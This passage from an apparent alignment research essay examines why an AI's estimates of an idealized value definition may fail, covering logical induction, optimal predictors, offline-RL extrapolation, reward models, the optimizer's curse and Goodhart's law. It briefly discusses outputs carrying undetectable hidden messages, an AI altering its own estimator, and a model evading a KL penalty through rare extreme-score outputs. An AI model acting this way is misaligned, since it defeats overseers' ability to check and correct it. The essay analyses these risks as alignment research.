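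None of these results applies to a particular day. Someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because the criterion allows any finite number of bad days. Provability induction gives no date by which the prices will be accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't direct them toward particular questions.

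The proofs also depend on the prover eventually settling every provable statement. Given unlimited time, it would settle even statements about the verdict of a million-year simulation. But if an AI runs for only thirty years, bets on that verdict will not be settled in that time, so no trader will make money by holding one until it pays. The prices of these bets can improve only through their connections with statements that the prover does settle, such as statements about shorter deliberations.

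One guarantee explicitly requires feedback on earlier cases. Let P_i be the probability that the market gives to the ith statement on day i, and let T_i be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The weights w_i, between 0 and 1, pick out the cases of interest, such as plans for hospitals. The market's average bias on the first n statements is

B_n = Σ w_i (P_i − T_i) / Σ w_i

If an efficient program can work out the truth of each chosen case before the market has to price the next one, B_n goes to zero. Without this feedback, B_n is only guaranteed to come arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. It may stray far from zero in between, but if it converges, it converges to zero. An AI could get the necessary feedback for month-long deliberations and learn to predict their verdicts without bias, but it will never get that feedback for million-year deliberations.

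The weaker guarantee allows for sequences like one that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, in which statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the statements in a group are true if a certain distant digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. If the digits are unpredictable, 50% is the right probability for every statement. But when a group of a billion turns out to be true, the reasoner has given 50% to a billion true statements.

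Moral questions could produce similar groups. Suppose the verdicts on a thousand plans all depend on whether the simulated person would eventually conclude that insect suffering matters. An AI that gives this a 50% chance may be reasoning well, but its errors on the thousand plans won't cancel out, because they all have the same cause.

Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, and their prices settle strictly between $0 and $1. If κ is the complexity of such a statement in bits, roughly the length of the shortest program that prints it, the price stays at least C × 2^(−κ) away from both ends, for some positive constant C. The AI would remain uncertain about any part of D that depends on such a statement, however long it thought.

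### Approaching Kolmogorov complexity from above

In the discussion of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku suggested a finite approximation to Kolmogorov complexity that is easy to set up. The computer starts with a program that contains the data and records its length. It then runs all shorter programs side by side, giving each a little more time in turn, and lowers the recorded length whenever it finds a shorter one that prints the data. The recorded length eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell in general when it has, because some of the shorter programs will still be running and no method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

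A limit on the remaining error would help, but no program can provide a useful one. Suppose a checking program sometimes certifies that a string's complexity is above a certain figure, and never makes a mistake. If the checker and a short search program total less than 10,000 bits, the checker can never certify that any string's complexity is above 10,000 bits, even though almost every million-bit string has a complexity close to a million. Otherwise the two programs could find and print such a string, which is the same contradiction that proves Kolmogorov complexity uncomputable.

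Suppose the best known program for a brain's behaviour is a billion bits long. The checker can't rule out that a program of 20,000 bits would do the same job. A logical inductor can't reach certainty either, because for large enough program lengths, the statement that no shorter program exists can be true but unprovable, and the inductor's probability for it then stays below 1 forever.

In Ku's definition, an error in estimating a description's length matters most when it changes which algorithm is chosen. Suppose Ruth drinks most evenings and regrets it most mornings. Two candidate algorithms match the causal structure of her brain and represent her as equally rational, so the choice between them depends on compression. According to algorithm A, Ruth values drinking, and her morning regrets are a habit of speech. According to algorithm B, she values sobriety, but her self-control fails when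 she is tired. Neither algorithm predicts her perfectly, so each description also needs a list of corrections.

| Length in bits | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | B after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm itself | 40,000 | 47,000 | 41,000 |
| Corrections to its predictions | 12,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 52,000 | 56,000 | 50,000 |

At first, algorithm A is shorter. Then a programmer notices that a simple daily cycle of tiredness can replace a long table in algorithm B, which saves 6,000 bits and makes B shorter than A. A plan to close the bars near Ruth's home might score 0.2 by A's account of her values and 0.8 by B's. An AI that always uses the shortest description found so far would then raise its estimate from 0.2 to 0.8, even though nobody has learned anything new about Ruth. If someone later cut A to 49,000 bits, the estimate would drop back to 0.2.

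Averaging the two algorithms, with more weight on the shorter one, would hardly smooth the jump. The usual weighting halves an algorithm's weight for each extra bit of length, so an algorithm that is 2,000 bits shorter gets 2^2000 times the weight of the other.

The AI can make its estimate steadier by treating the question as logically uncertain. Before the discovery, it might have given A a 70% chance of being shorter in the end, which gives an estimate of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. If the discovery reduced that chance to 25%, the estimate would rise to 0.65. That is still a large change for one programming trick, and the AI has no theorem for judging whether 70% was a sensible starting figure.

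Designers could avoid the problem by counting only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps, or by penalizing long running times as Leake and Persson do. This makes the quantity computable, but it also changes the definition D, which may then yield a different account of Ruth. Any error in either account of what she values is part of D − V.

### Which definitions an efficient program can estimate

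Logical induction applies to every statement in a formal language, but its guarantees may take effect very late. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) considers what an efficient program can achieve, using average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are on typical inputs. It treats the answer to a problem that is too hard to solve exactly as a random variable, and the program estimates its expected value. An estimator is optimal if, roughly, no other polynomial-time program is more accurate on average. For a very hard problem, even the optimal estimate may be little better than a guess.

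Kosoy also called these estimators optimal predictors. In an online discussion with Christiano, Kosoy used them to argue that only some utility functions are feasible goals for an AI. Every function has an optimal predictor, but the predictor may need "advice", extra information that its builders must supply. In general, this advice is as hard to produce as the function is to compute. An extreme case would be a table of million-year verdicts, which a small AI could look up in an instant, but only after somebody had run the simulations. A faster AI wouldn't remove the obstacle, because its builders would still have to produce the advice.

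Some functions have optimal predictors that need no advice. These include the functions Kosoy calls generatable, for which it is easy to produce random questions together with their answers, or with noisy answers that are right on average. This can be easy even when the questions are hard to answer. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and record the product as the question and the smaller prime as the answer, but recovering that prime from the product is much harder. Generatable functions are roughly the ones a program can learn from labeled examples.

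Nobody knows how to produce pairs of plans and million-year verdicts with little computation, and Kosoy saw no structure in Christiano's simulation that would make this possible. The running time also makes complexity classes misleading. They depend on how the computation a problem requires grows with its size, so a problem still counts as easy if every case requires the same enormous fixed amount. An AI with such a goal might in theory be able to improve itself without limit but still take an absurdly long time to become useful.

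Kosoy's alternative was to generate artificial agents with known utility functions, train a program to infer these functions from the agents' behaviour, and then apply the program to people. The examples are easy to produce because the researcher chooses the answer first, as in the factoring case. Christiano objected that the AI would have to be unable to tell the artificial agents from people. An AI might recognize that people can solve Sudoku puzzles even if it didn't know how to solve them the way people do, so it could distinguish people from agents that couldn't solve them. He expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could simulate even vaguely human-like agents.

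Christiano also pointed out that an AI may be able to learn to predict a utility function but not to maximize it. Suppose that a person strongly objects to outputs that contain a hidden message. Trainers can easily generate examples by hiding messages on purpose. But if the messages are well hidden, no efficient program can tell whether the AI's own output contains one, so nobody can train the AI to avoid them. Kosoy agreed and proposed a stricter condition, which requires an efficient procedure that presents a situation, waits for the AI's choice and then estimates how good that choice was. A million-year verdict fails this condition too, unless someone finds an efficient way to estimate it for any plan the AI produces.

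They still disagreed about how much this matters. Christiano took people as evidence that an agent can work effectively towards a goal it can't evaluate, since a person trying to maximize the output of some elaborate process of reflection would be as good as anyone else at surviving and gathering resources. Kosoy replied that people can do this only for special goals, because our intuitions about formal statements come from experience with proofs and so should be reliable only for statements with short proofs or disproofs. Christiano conceded that an optimal predictor for such a process was almost certainly out of reach, but he thought an AI doing its best would be good enough. He still considered the approach a plan B at most, and he later proposed a definition that would be easier to estimate.

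Without an optimal predictor, this theory gives no guarantee that an AI's estimates of D will be good, though they still could be. Christiano's comparison with people covers both acquiring resources and judging what D favours, but these abilities improve in different ways. An AI finds out fairly soon whether its attempts to gather money and computers have worked, and it can get better at them with practice. It never learns the million-year verdict on what it does with those resources, so it could become very good at acquiring them for the sake of D while remaining a poor judge of what D favours.

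## Errors outside the cases the estimator learned from

Nobody can supply million-year verdicts, so the designers of an estimator have to train it on judgments that are easier to get and hope that what it learns carries over. Researchers use the term extrapolation error for mistakes on options unlike those in the training data. An estimator of D risks this kind of error on almost everything, because even when a plan is familiar, the training data doesn't show what someone would think of it after a million years.

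### Where the training data could come from

The designers could run the process in the definition briefly, as in the hospital example, but even fairly careful judgments are slow to produce. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, notes that one judgment could take five hours of thought and research and yields a single training example. Ought therefore worked with researchers at Oxford on using many quick judgments to help predict a smaller number of slow ones.

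*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes about 25,000 judgments by more than 800 people on political claims and on estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. For the estimation questions, people gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it over the next minute and again over the following three. The best algorithm predicted the slow judgments with a mean squared error of 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always guessing 50%. When the researchers withheld about 97% of the slow judgments from training, the lowest error was still only 0.112.

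Evans and colleagues warn that their dataset has serious limitations, so the result is less encouraging for an estimator of D than it sounds. The quick and slow judgments were too similar, so the experiment couldn't show much about cases in which more thought reverses a verdict. Even the "slow" judgments took eight minutes at most.

Another way to save computation is to simulate a simpler person. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger to show why this is risky. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But being able to suffer from hunger may be part of why people care when others are hungry. The essay makes this argument about the definition itself. If D specifies the full person and only the training runs leave out hunger, any resulting difference in the verdicts becomes part of the estimation gap.

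The estimator can most easily learn from what people already say and do. This evidence covers an enormous range of subjects, but the judgments in it come from people with ordinary lifespans and are mostly about plans that somebody has already thought of.

A large dataset doesn't help if it covers the wrong questions. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines training a program to predict his answers to random questions. Almost all random strings of text are gibberish, so the program could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question anyone would really ask. He proposes having the program also predict which questions it will be asked, and drawing the training questions from those predictions. A person still has to answer some of them, spending a few days on each with the program's help on related questions. That isn't enough time to reach a verdict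 that would take a million years.

### Two curves through the same data

Rules that fit the same data can disagree about everything else. Let x measure the length of a deliberation on a scale where each step multiplies the time by ten, so that x = 0 is one hour and x = 10 is ten billion hours, or a little over a million years. The designers simulate the person's thoughts on the hospital plan at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and get a verdict of 0.9 each time. One rule that fits these data is f(x) = 0.9. Another is

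g(x) = 0.9 − 0.6 × x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) / 5040

The product is zero at all four data points, so the two rules agree there exactly. At x = 10 the product is 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5040, and the second rule gives 0.3.

| Length of deliberation | x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 hours (4 days) | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 hours (6 weeks) | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
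| 100,000 hours (11 years) | 5 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 100 million hours (11,000 years) | 8 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10 billion hours (1.1 million years) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Replacing the 0.6 with other numbers gives rules that fit the data equally well but end anywhere from 0 to 1. Even an eleven-year run, a hundred times longer than the longest in the data, would barely separate f from g. Real deliberation would probably be less smooth. If the person suddenly noticed the flaw after forty thousand years, the eleven-year run would show no change.

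Learning algorithms tend to favour simple rules, and f is much simpler than g. That preference often works well, but here it gives the right answer only if the person doesn't change their mind after six weeks. Data on other plans could help. For example, if simulated people often turn against plans with a single point of failure in their fifth week, the network can learn to give all such plans lower ratings. But it can't learn this way about a type of flaw that takes everyone thousands of years to find.

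### Unfamiliar plans, unfamiliar reasoners and biased shortcuts

Different causes of error in an estimate need different remedies. The simplest cause is a plan unlike those in the training data. People wrote those plans, and a capable AI may come up with ones that no person would. Designers can reduce this problem by collecting judgments on stranger plans, including the AI's own.

An estimate can also be wrong about an ordinary plan because the person judging it in D is so unusual. Nobody has ever thought for a million years with an unlimited computer and copies of themselves. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku asks whether such people would grow wiser, keep their moral blind spots, go subtly insane or gradually turn into different people. Ku meant this as an objection to Christiano's definition, so it mainly concerns D − V. But this uncertainty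 also makes D harder to estimate, since the estimator has to predict which of these would happen.

Christiano gives a smaller example in the Arbital essay. Someone flips 100,000 coins, and the results spell out a sensible question about scientific method. They might well conclude that something fishy is going on, and he thinks their next actions are hard to predict and essentially impossible to test. The hypothetical user in QACI, who expects random data in a file and finds a request instead, is in a similar position. More data about plans wouldn't help much here, but a definition that put people in more ordinary circumstances might.

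Less thorough versions of D can also be biased in one direction. Evans and colleagues mention a video lecture that seems useful until a student checks the facts and finds many errors. Quick ratings of such lectures will be too high on average, and collecting more of them won't correct the bias. Short deliberations may similarly overrate plans with obvious benefits and hidden flaws.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which an agent can, at each step, be greedy and earn 1 point or be patient and earn nothing. Later, it receives a large penalty if it was ever greedy. With ten steps and a penalty of 100, constant greed earns −90 and constant patience earns 0. But a learner trained on only the first ten steps scores greed at 10 and patience at 0, and more data of the same length will only make it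 more confident in this wrong ranking.

In another of their examples, an agent chooses left or right at the start and finds out only at the end whether it has won. The learner sees only short segments from the middle, which are identical either way, so no algorithm could learn the better choice from them, even with unlimited data. The equivalent for an estimator of D would be two plans that people discuss in just the same way for six weeks but eventually reach opposite verdicts on. Designers can measure how verdicts drift between an hour and six weeks and correct for it, but this assumes that the drift continues in the same way after six weeks.

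### Estimates that build on other estimates

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have studied extrapolation error in detail. In this setting, an agent learns from a fixed record of past experience and can't try anything for itself. It typically learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a common method adjusts this estimate towards the target

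y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The maximum is over every action a′ available in the next state, including actions that nobody took there. The network has to extrapolate the values of those actions.

Suppose doctors gave only one treatment, worth 5, at a certain stage of an illness. The network estimates 9 for an untried treatment that is worth 1. The target for the previous stage then uses the 9, so the network overrates that stage by 4 (ignoring discounting), and the error passes back to the stages before it. An agent that could experiment would try the new treatment, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline agent never gets that result, however long it trains.

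Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem and showed how severe it could be. In one experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot using the same algorithm and the same data. One agent collected the data by acting, and the other only learned from them. The second did much worse in every trial. When an agent learned from recordings of an expert, it soon began to prefer actions the expert hadn't taken, and its value estimates grew out of control. Fujimoto and colleagues got better results by restricting the agent to actions similar to those in the data.

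An estimator of D could also learn from its own estimates. It could predict the million-year verdict from the person's notes at the end of one day, using its own prediction from the next day's notes as the target. This would suit a definition like QACI, which already divides a long reflection into a chain of days. Designers could collect real data on single days, but a million years contains about 365 million days, and errors could accumulate across them.

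Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found that accumulated errors are a problem even with abundant data. They gave offline methods up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount, and removed goals that might require extrapolation. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all four robotics tasks, and much larger networks didn't fix this. They traced much of the trouble to long chains of estimates, in which the errors in each estimate carry over into the target for the one before it. Using fewer, longer links improved performance. But a method that shortens the chain by ignoring distant consequences can choose greed, as in Nidadala and Guthi's example.

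*Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls extrapolation the field's central challenge, and describes methods that lower the value estimates for unseen actions or avoid evaluating those actions at all. Agents also fail for other reasons. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that value estimates often limited performance less than how well the agent turned them into behaviour and how well that behaviour carried over to new states. Avoiding extrapolation entirely can also be too strict. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which a limited, controlled amount of it improved results.

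When an estimator marks down unfamiliar options, the size of the reduction may matter less than whether it is the same for equivalent options. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained networks to control a robot arm mounted at four points on a circle, then tested them with the arm at other points. When the training values were too low by the same amount in equivalent positions, the networks still performed almost perfectly, even with errors about ten times the maximum return. When the errors differed between equivalent positions, performance fell as the errors grew. By analogy, an estimator trained on plans in English should not give the same plan a lower value because it is written in Portuguese, since that could change which plan ranks highest.

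### Extending a concept to new cases

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed that AIs should learn to extend concepts sensibly when the world changes, which he calls concept extrapolation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The AI then learns to change the text, so it can produce an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the AI to detect that two features which always occurred together no longer do, and to generate a candidate goal for each.

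Unlabelled data can show which features to separate. If every training image has two zeros or two ones, one above the other, the label could depend on the top digit, the bottom digit or any small piece of either. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one suggest that the important distinction is between top and bottom. Similarly, an estimator of D might learn from plans whose D scores it isn't given that being popular at first and working well later are different things.

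Armstrong acknowledges that the wrong candidate can fit the data best. If an AI learns about happiness from videos, "videos of happy people" will always match its rewards more closely than "happy people". He strongly believes, but has not proved, that an AI with a good model of the world would find that the intended concept fits nearly as well. The estimator in the hospital example has the same problem. "What the person would think after six weeks" fits its training data perfectly, so "what the person would think after a million years" can't fit better.

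The main objection is that a concept may have several equally natural extensions. Armstrong's own example is temperature, which began as the difference between hot and cold days. Physicists now define it in terms of energy and entropy, but the feeling of warmth, which neuroscientists can study, extends the original idea just as naturally.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raises a more extreme case. He wants his bank balance to be high, but all the evidence so far is also consistent with his wanting it high only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at them. He compares them to "grue", a philosopher's invented term for something that is green until some date and blue afterwards.

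This reply is convincing for the blockchain, whose length has nothing to do with why anyone wants money. It is weaker for a million-year verdict, because people do change their minds when they think for longer. There is a good reason for the hospital reversal, but six weeks of deliberation may contain no hint of it.

When several candidates remain, Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose the hospital plan scores 0.9 on one candidate and 0.3 on another, while the clinics score 0.6 on both. Both plans average 0.6. Adding logarithms ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the scores, which gives 0.27 for the hospitals and 0.36 for the clinics, so the AI opens the clinics. The method is less useful if the candidates are exact opposites, with one score always equal to 1 minus the other. The product is then highest for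 plans that score 0.5 on both, which is not a good score on either. Armstrong agrees that strictly opposed values are a problem, and describes the method as a placeholder.

He also judges success differently from someone estimating D. He doesn't think there is a single true set of human values, so he would accept any of a family of extensions that people could live with. But D gives each plan one exact score, so if two equally natural extensions disagree about a plan, at least one of them is wrong about D, even if people could live with either.

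### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

A reward model is a network that learns from examples of people's preferences to score an AI's outputs, so it is a learned estimate of human judgment. Training an AI to get high scores from a reward model can make the model's errors worse, but reward models also make errors on unfamiliar inputs that nobody selected for their scores.

The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports a test in which a reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar kinds of prompts and responses. Accuracy fell to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages. Some of the larger drop may be because damaged text is harder to judge. The survey describes the general problem as far from solved.

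A reward model's design affects how well it copes with new responses. An implicit reward model calculates its score from the probabilities that a language model gives to the words of a response. An explicit one has a separate component that scores the network's internal representation of the text. The explicit kind copes better, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proposes that this is because the internal representation captures meaning, so what the model learns can carry over to a response that uses entirely different words.

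Later results are mixed. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can recognize which of several styles a prompt calls for, and four models it lists averaged between 65% and 70%. *RM-OPD* (2026) combines the skills of several specialist models. It scored 61.0% on a chat test outside its training subjects, compared with 59.4% for the model it started from. But on one creative writing test it scored 65.0%, lower than a simpler training method's 67.7%.

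*OpenReward* (2025) is more encouraging. This reward model learned from only 27,000 examples but substantially outperformed strong competitors on unfamiliar benchmarks. Its developers attribute this partly to the way it looks up outside evidence and reasons about it before giving a judgment. An estimator of D that did the same for each plan might also extrapolate better than one that gave an immediate score.

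These tests mostly cover unfamiliar inputs, which correspond to unfamiliar plans. Each benchmark needs an answer key, so it can include only questions that somebody can already answer. A reward model could answer every question correctly and still give the hospital plan a score of 0.9.

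## Why the option with the highest estimate is likely to be overrated

If an AI carries out the plan with the highest estimate, that plan is likely to be overrated, even when the estimator's errors cancel out on average across all plans. A plan can reach the top of the list because it is good or because its estimate is much too high, so large overestimates are more common among the top plans than among plans in general.

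Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) analyses this effect for business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several investments and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The executive who picks that option gets 0, which is on average 0.85 less than the estimate.

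The disappointment grows with the number of options.

| Number of options, all worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

With ten options, the highest estimate is too low only if all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand times.

### What the curse depends on

The optimizer's curse matters only if the agent compares many options, the errors in its estimates differ from one option to the next, those errors aren't small compared with the real differences in value, and nothing corrects for them.

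If the hospital plan were the only plan, its estimate would be as likely to be too low as too high. If the network rated every plan 0.2 too high, the ranking would still be right. Similarly, if the verdicts on a thousand plans all depend in the same way on whether insect suffering matters, the AI may be badly wrong about all of them, but comparing them doesn't make the error worse.

The option with the highest estimate tends to be less overrated when the options' true values are far apart compared with the errors in the estimates. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart, with the same errors as before. When the distance was 1, the average disappointment was 0.54 and the agent chose the best option 73% of the time. When it was 3, the average disappointment was 0.07 and the agent chose the best option 98% of the time. (These figures are from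 Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A mistake in the original simulation had made the disappointment look much smaller.) An AI that compares a million plans is unlikely to have such a clear winner, because with so many plans, several near the top will usually be almost equally good.

The curse can lead to a worse choice as well as to disappointment. Yudkowsky gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the errors have a standard deviation of $100. All the errors are normally distributed and unbiased. The highest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages about $12.30 among the good actions and about $96 among the bad ones. A bad action's estimate exceeds $12.30 when its error exceeds $32.30, which happens 37%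 of the time, so the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 90%. The agent therefore nearly always loses $20 when it could have gained $10, because it knows so little about the bad actions.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends to anyone comparing uncertain estimates, is to combine each estimate with what the agent already knew about options of that kind. Suppose that D is normally distributed across plans, with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that the estimator adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. After seeing the estimate D̂, the agent should give each possible value of D a probability proportional to

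exp(−(D − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(D̂ − D)² / 2σ²)

The first factor reflects how common plans of that value are, and the second how likely such a plan is to get this estimate. The product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (D − m)/τ² = (D̂ − D)/σ², and solving for D gives the corrected estimate:

E[D | D̂] = m + k(D̂ − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

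The agent moves each estimate towards the mean, and moves unreliable estimates further. In Yudkowsky's example, the ten true values have a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. They aren't normally distributed, but the formula still works well. For the good actions k is 0.98, so an estimate of $12.30 becomes about $12. For the bad ones k is 0.022, so an estimate of $96 becomes about −$2.80. A bad action would now need an estimate of about $770 to be chosen, which would take an error of nearly eight standard deviations.

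If all the estimates are equally reliable, the correction doesn't change the ranking. Suppose there are 100 plans, and both the true values and the errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages about 3.5, but the plan that gets it is worth only about 1.8 on average. A random plan would be worth 0 on average, so the AI still does well to take the top-rated plan, as long as it expects about 1.8 from it.

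An agent that has made the right correction isn't disappointed on average, however many options it compares. Its expected value for each plan is the average of D over all the cases in which it would see the same evidence. Its choice depends only on that evidence, so it learns nothing new from the fact that a plan ranked highest. The original estimates were unbiased only in the sense that plans with a given true value get estimates that average to that value. The agent knows a plan's estimate but not its true value, so it needs the average true value of plans with that estimate. In the example with 100 plans, that average is 1 for plans with an estimate of 2.

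A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the correction only produces new estimates with the same problem. The objection holds if the correction is wrong. To correct its estimates properly, the agent has to know m, τ and σ, or have calibrated beliefs about them, and its beliefs have to be calibrated for the particular option it picks.

### Selecting for misplaced confidence

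Being calibrated across all plans is much easier than being calibrated at the top of the list. In the last example, the AI halves every estimate because it believes that errors have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose this is true of 999 plans in every 1,000, but the thousandth is unusual in a way the AI doesn't recognize, and its error has a standard deviation of 5.

If the AI considers 100 plans, there is a 90% chance that none of them is odd. In that case, it expects 1.8 from its choice and gets 1.8. If it considers a million plans, about 1,000 are odd. The highest estimate among the ordinary plans is about 6.9, and the highest among the odd ones is about 16.5. The AI picks the odd plan and expects 8.3 from it. But the proper correction for an odd plan is to divide its estimate by 26, so the plan is worth about 0.6. The ordinary plan with the highest estimate would have given the AI 3.4,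 and searching only 100 plans would usually have given it a better result too.

This AI correctly judges the reliability of 99.9% of its estimates. It does badly because it underestimates the uncertainty of the remaining plans and so corrects their estimates too little. The uncorrected error moves those plans to the top of the ranking, and a wider search finds more of them.

Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that Bayesian reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Bayes' rule removes predictable disappointment if the agent's starting beliefs are right, or in many cases if the truth is at least among the hypotheses it considers. An agent that is a small part of the world can't count on either condition. Demski would rather have an agent that learns to correct its estimates. For example, if plans it rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it should lower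 its estimates for such plans. But an agent can learn this only from outcomes it has seen, and few of those will be at the extremes. An AI that aims at D has no million-year verdicts to compare with its estimates.

The problem is hard to avoid by collecting more data beforehand. *AISC team report*, from a project at AI Safety Camp, points out that the best actions usually lie outside the region where designers know the true values. For those actions, the agent depends on its prior beliefs about how reliable the estimator is.

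### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its connection with a goal.

The optimizer's curse is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which affects every inexact measure. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise.

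In the extremal kind, the measure follows the goal over the observed range but not at the extremes. The model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or different rules may apply at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier essay by Garrabrant, gives an example. Let D̂ be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and let D be the remainder after dividing D̂ by 1,000. The two are equal in 1,000 cases out of 1,001. But an agent that picks the highest D̂ gets 1,000, the one exception, where D is 0.

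The causal kind occurs when an action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise the grades in the register by altering them, without teaching students any more. An AI that altered its own estimator would be doing much the same.

The adversarial kind requires another agent with different aims. In the standard story, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Similarly, someone who wanted the AI to adopt a bad plan could write the plan so that the network would rate it highly.

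Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal effects, so an AI can suffer from both while honestly trying to find the plan with the highest D. The Bayesian correction corrects for the regressional effect when the agent knows how much noise there is. In Garrabrant's remainder example, the correction would help only an agent that already suspected something was wrong at 1,000.

### Light and heavy tails

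How much good an AI gets from very strong selection depends on how often large errors occur. An error distribution has a light tail if the chance of an error above x falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−x), as x grows. It has a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly than every exponential. Normally distributed errors have light tails. The sizes of financial gains and losses are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

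Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why the shape of the error's distribution matters. Suppose the estimate is D plus an independent error, and the AI finds a plan with a huge estimate. If D and the error are both normally distributed, the most likely explanation is that both are fairly large, because very large values of either are so rare. Fewer than 1% of normally distributed values that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are at least 5 above it. Very large errors are much less rare if the error has a heavy tail. With a tail that falls as 1/x³, for example, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5. The huge estimate is then more likely to come from a single enormous error than from two moderately large numbers, so it provides almost no information about D.

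Suppose that 10% of plans are sound, with D = 1, and the rest are worthless, with D = 0. Each estimate is D plus an independent error, and it has no upper limit. The table compares three kinds of error. The probability of a large error falls exponentially with its size for Laplace errors, and as a power of its size for Student's t errors with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Estimate | Chance the plan is sound, normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
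|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 14% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 23% | 10% |

With normal errors, a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value. With Laplace errors, the expected true value stops rising once the estimate is high enough. With Student's t errors, a moderately high estimate is good evidence that a plan is good, but a plan with an estimate of 100 is, on average, hardly better than one picked at random.

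Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that this pattern holds generally when D has upper and lower limits and the errors are independent of D. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved related results for values with no upper limit. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential, the expected true value rises without limit as the AI selects for higher estimates. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the expected true value falls back to the average of all options, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

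Squeezing the scores into a range from 0 to 1 makes no difference to an AI that simply takes the top-rated plan, because the ranking stays the same. It does help with reinforcement learning, where the size of a score matters. Developers often penalize a model during training for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. If scores have a heavy tail, a model can get around the penalty by producing an output with a score above 1,000 once in every 200 attempts and behaving normally the rest of the time. This raises its average score by about 5 with very little divergence. By choosing rarer and more extreme outputs, it can make the divergence arbitrarily small. Kwa and colleagues note that a score with an upper limit rules this out.

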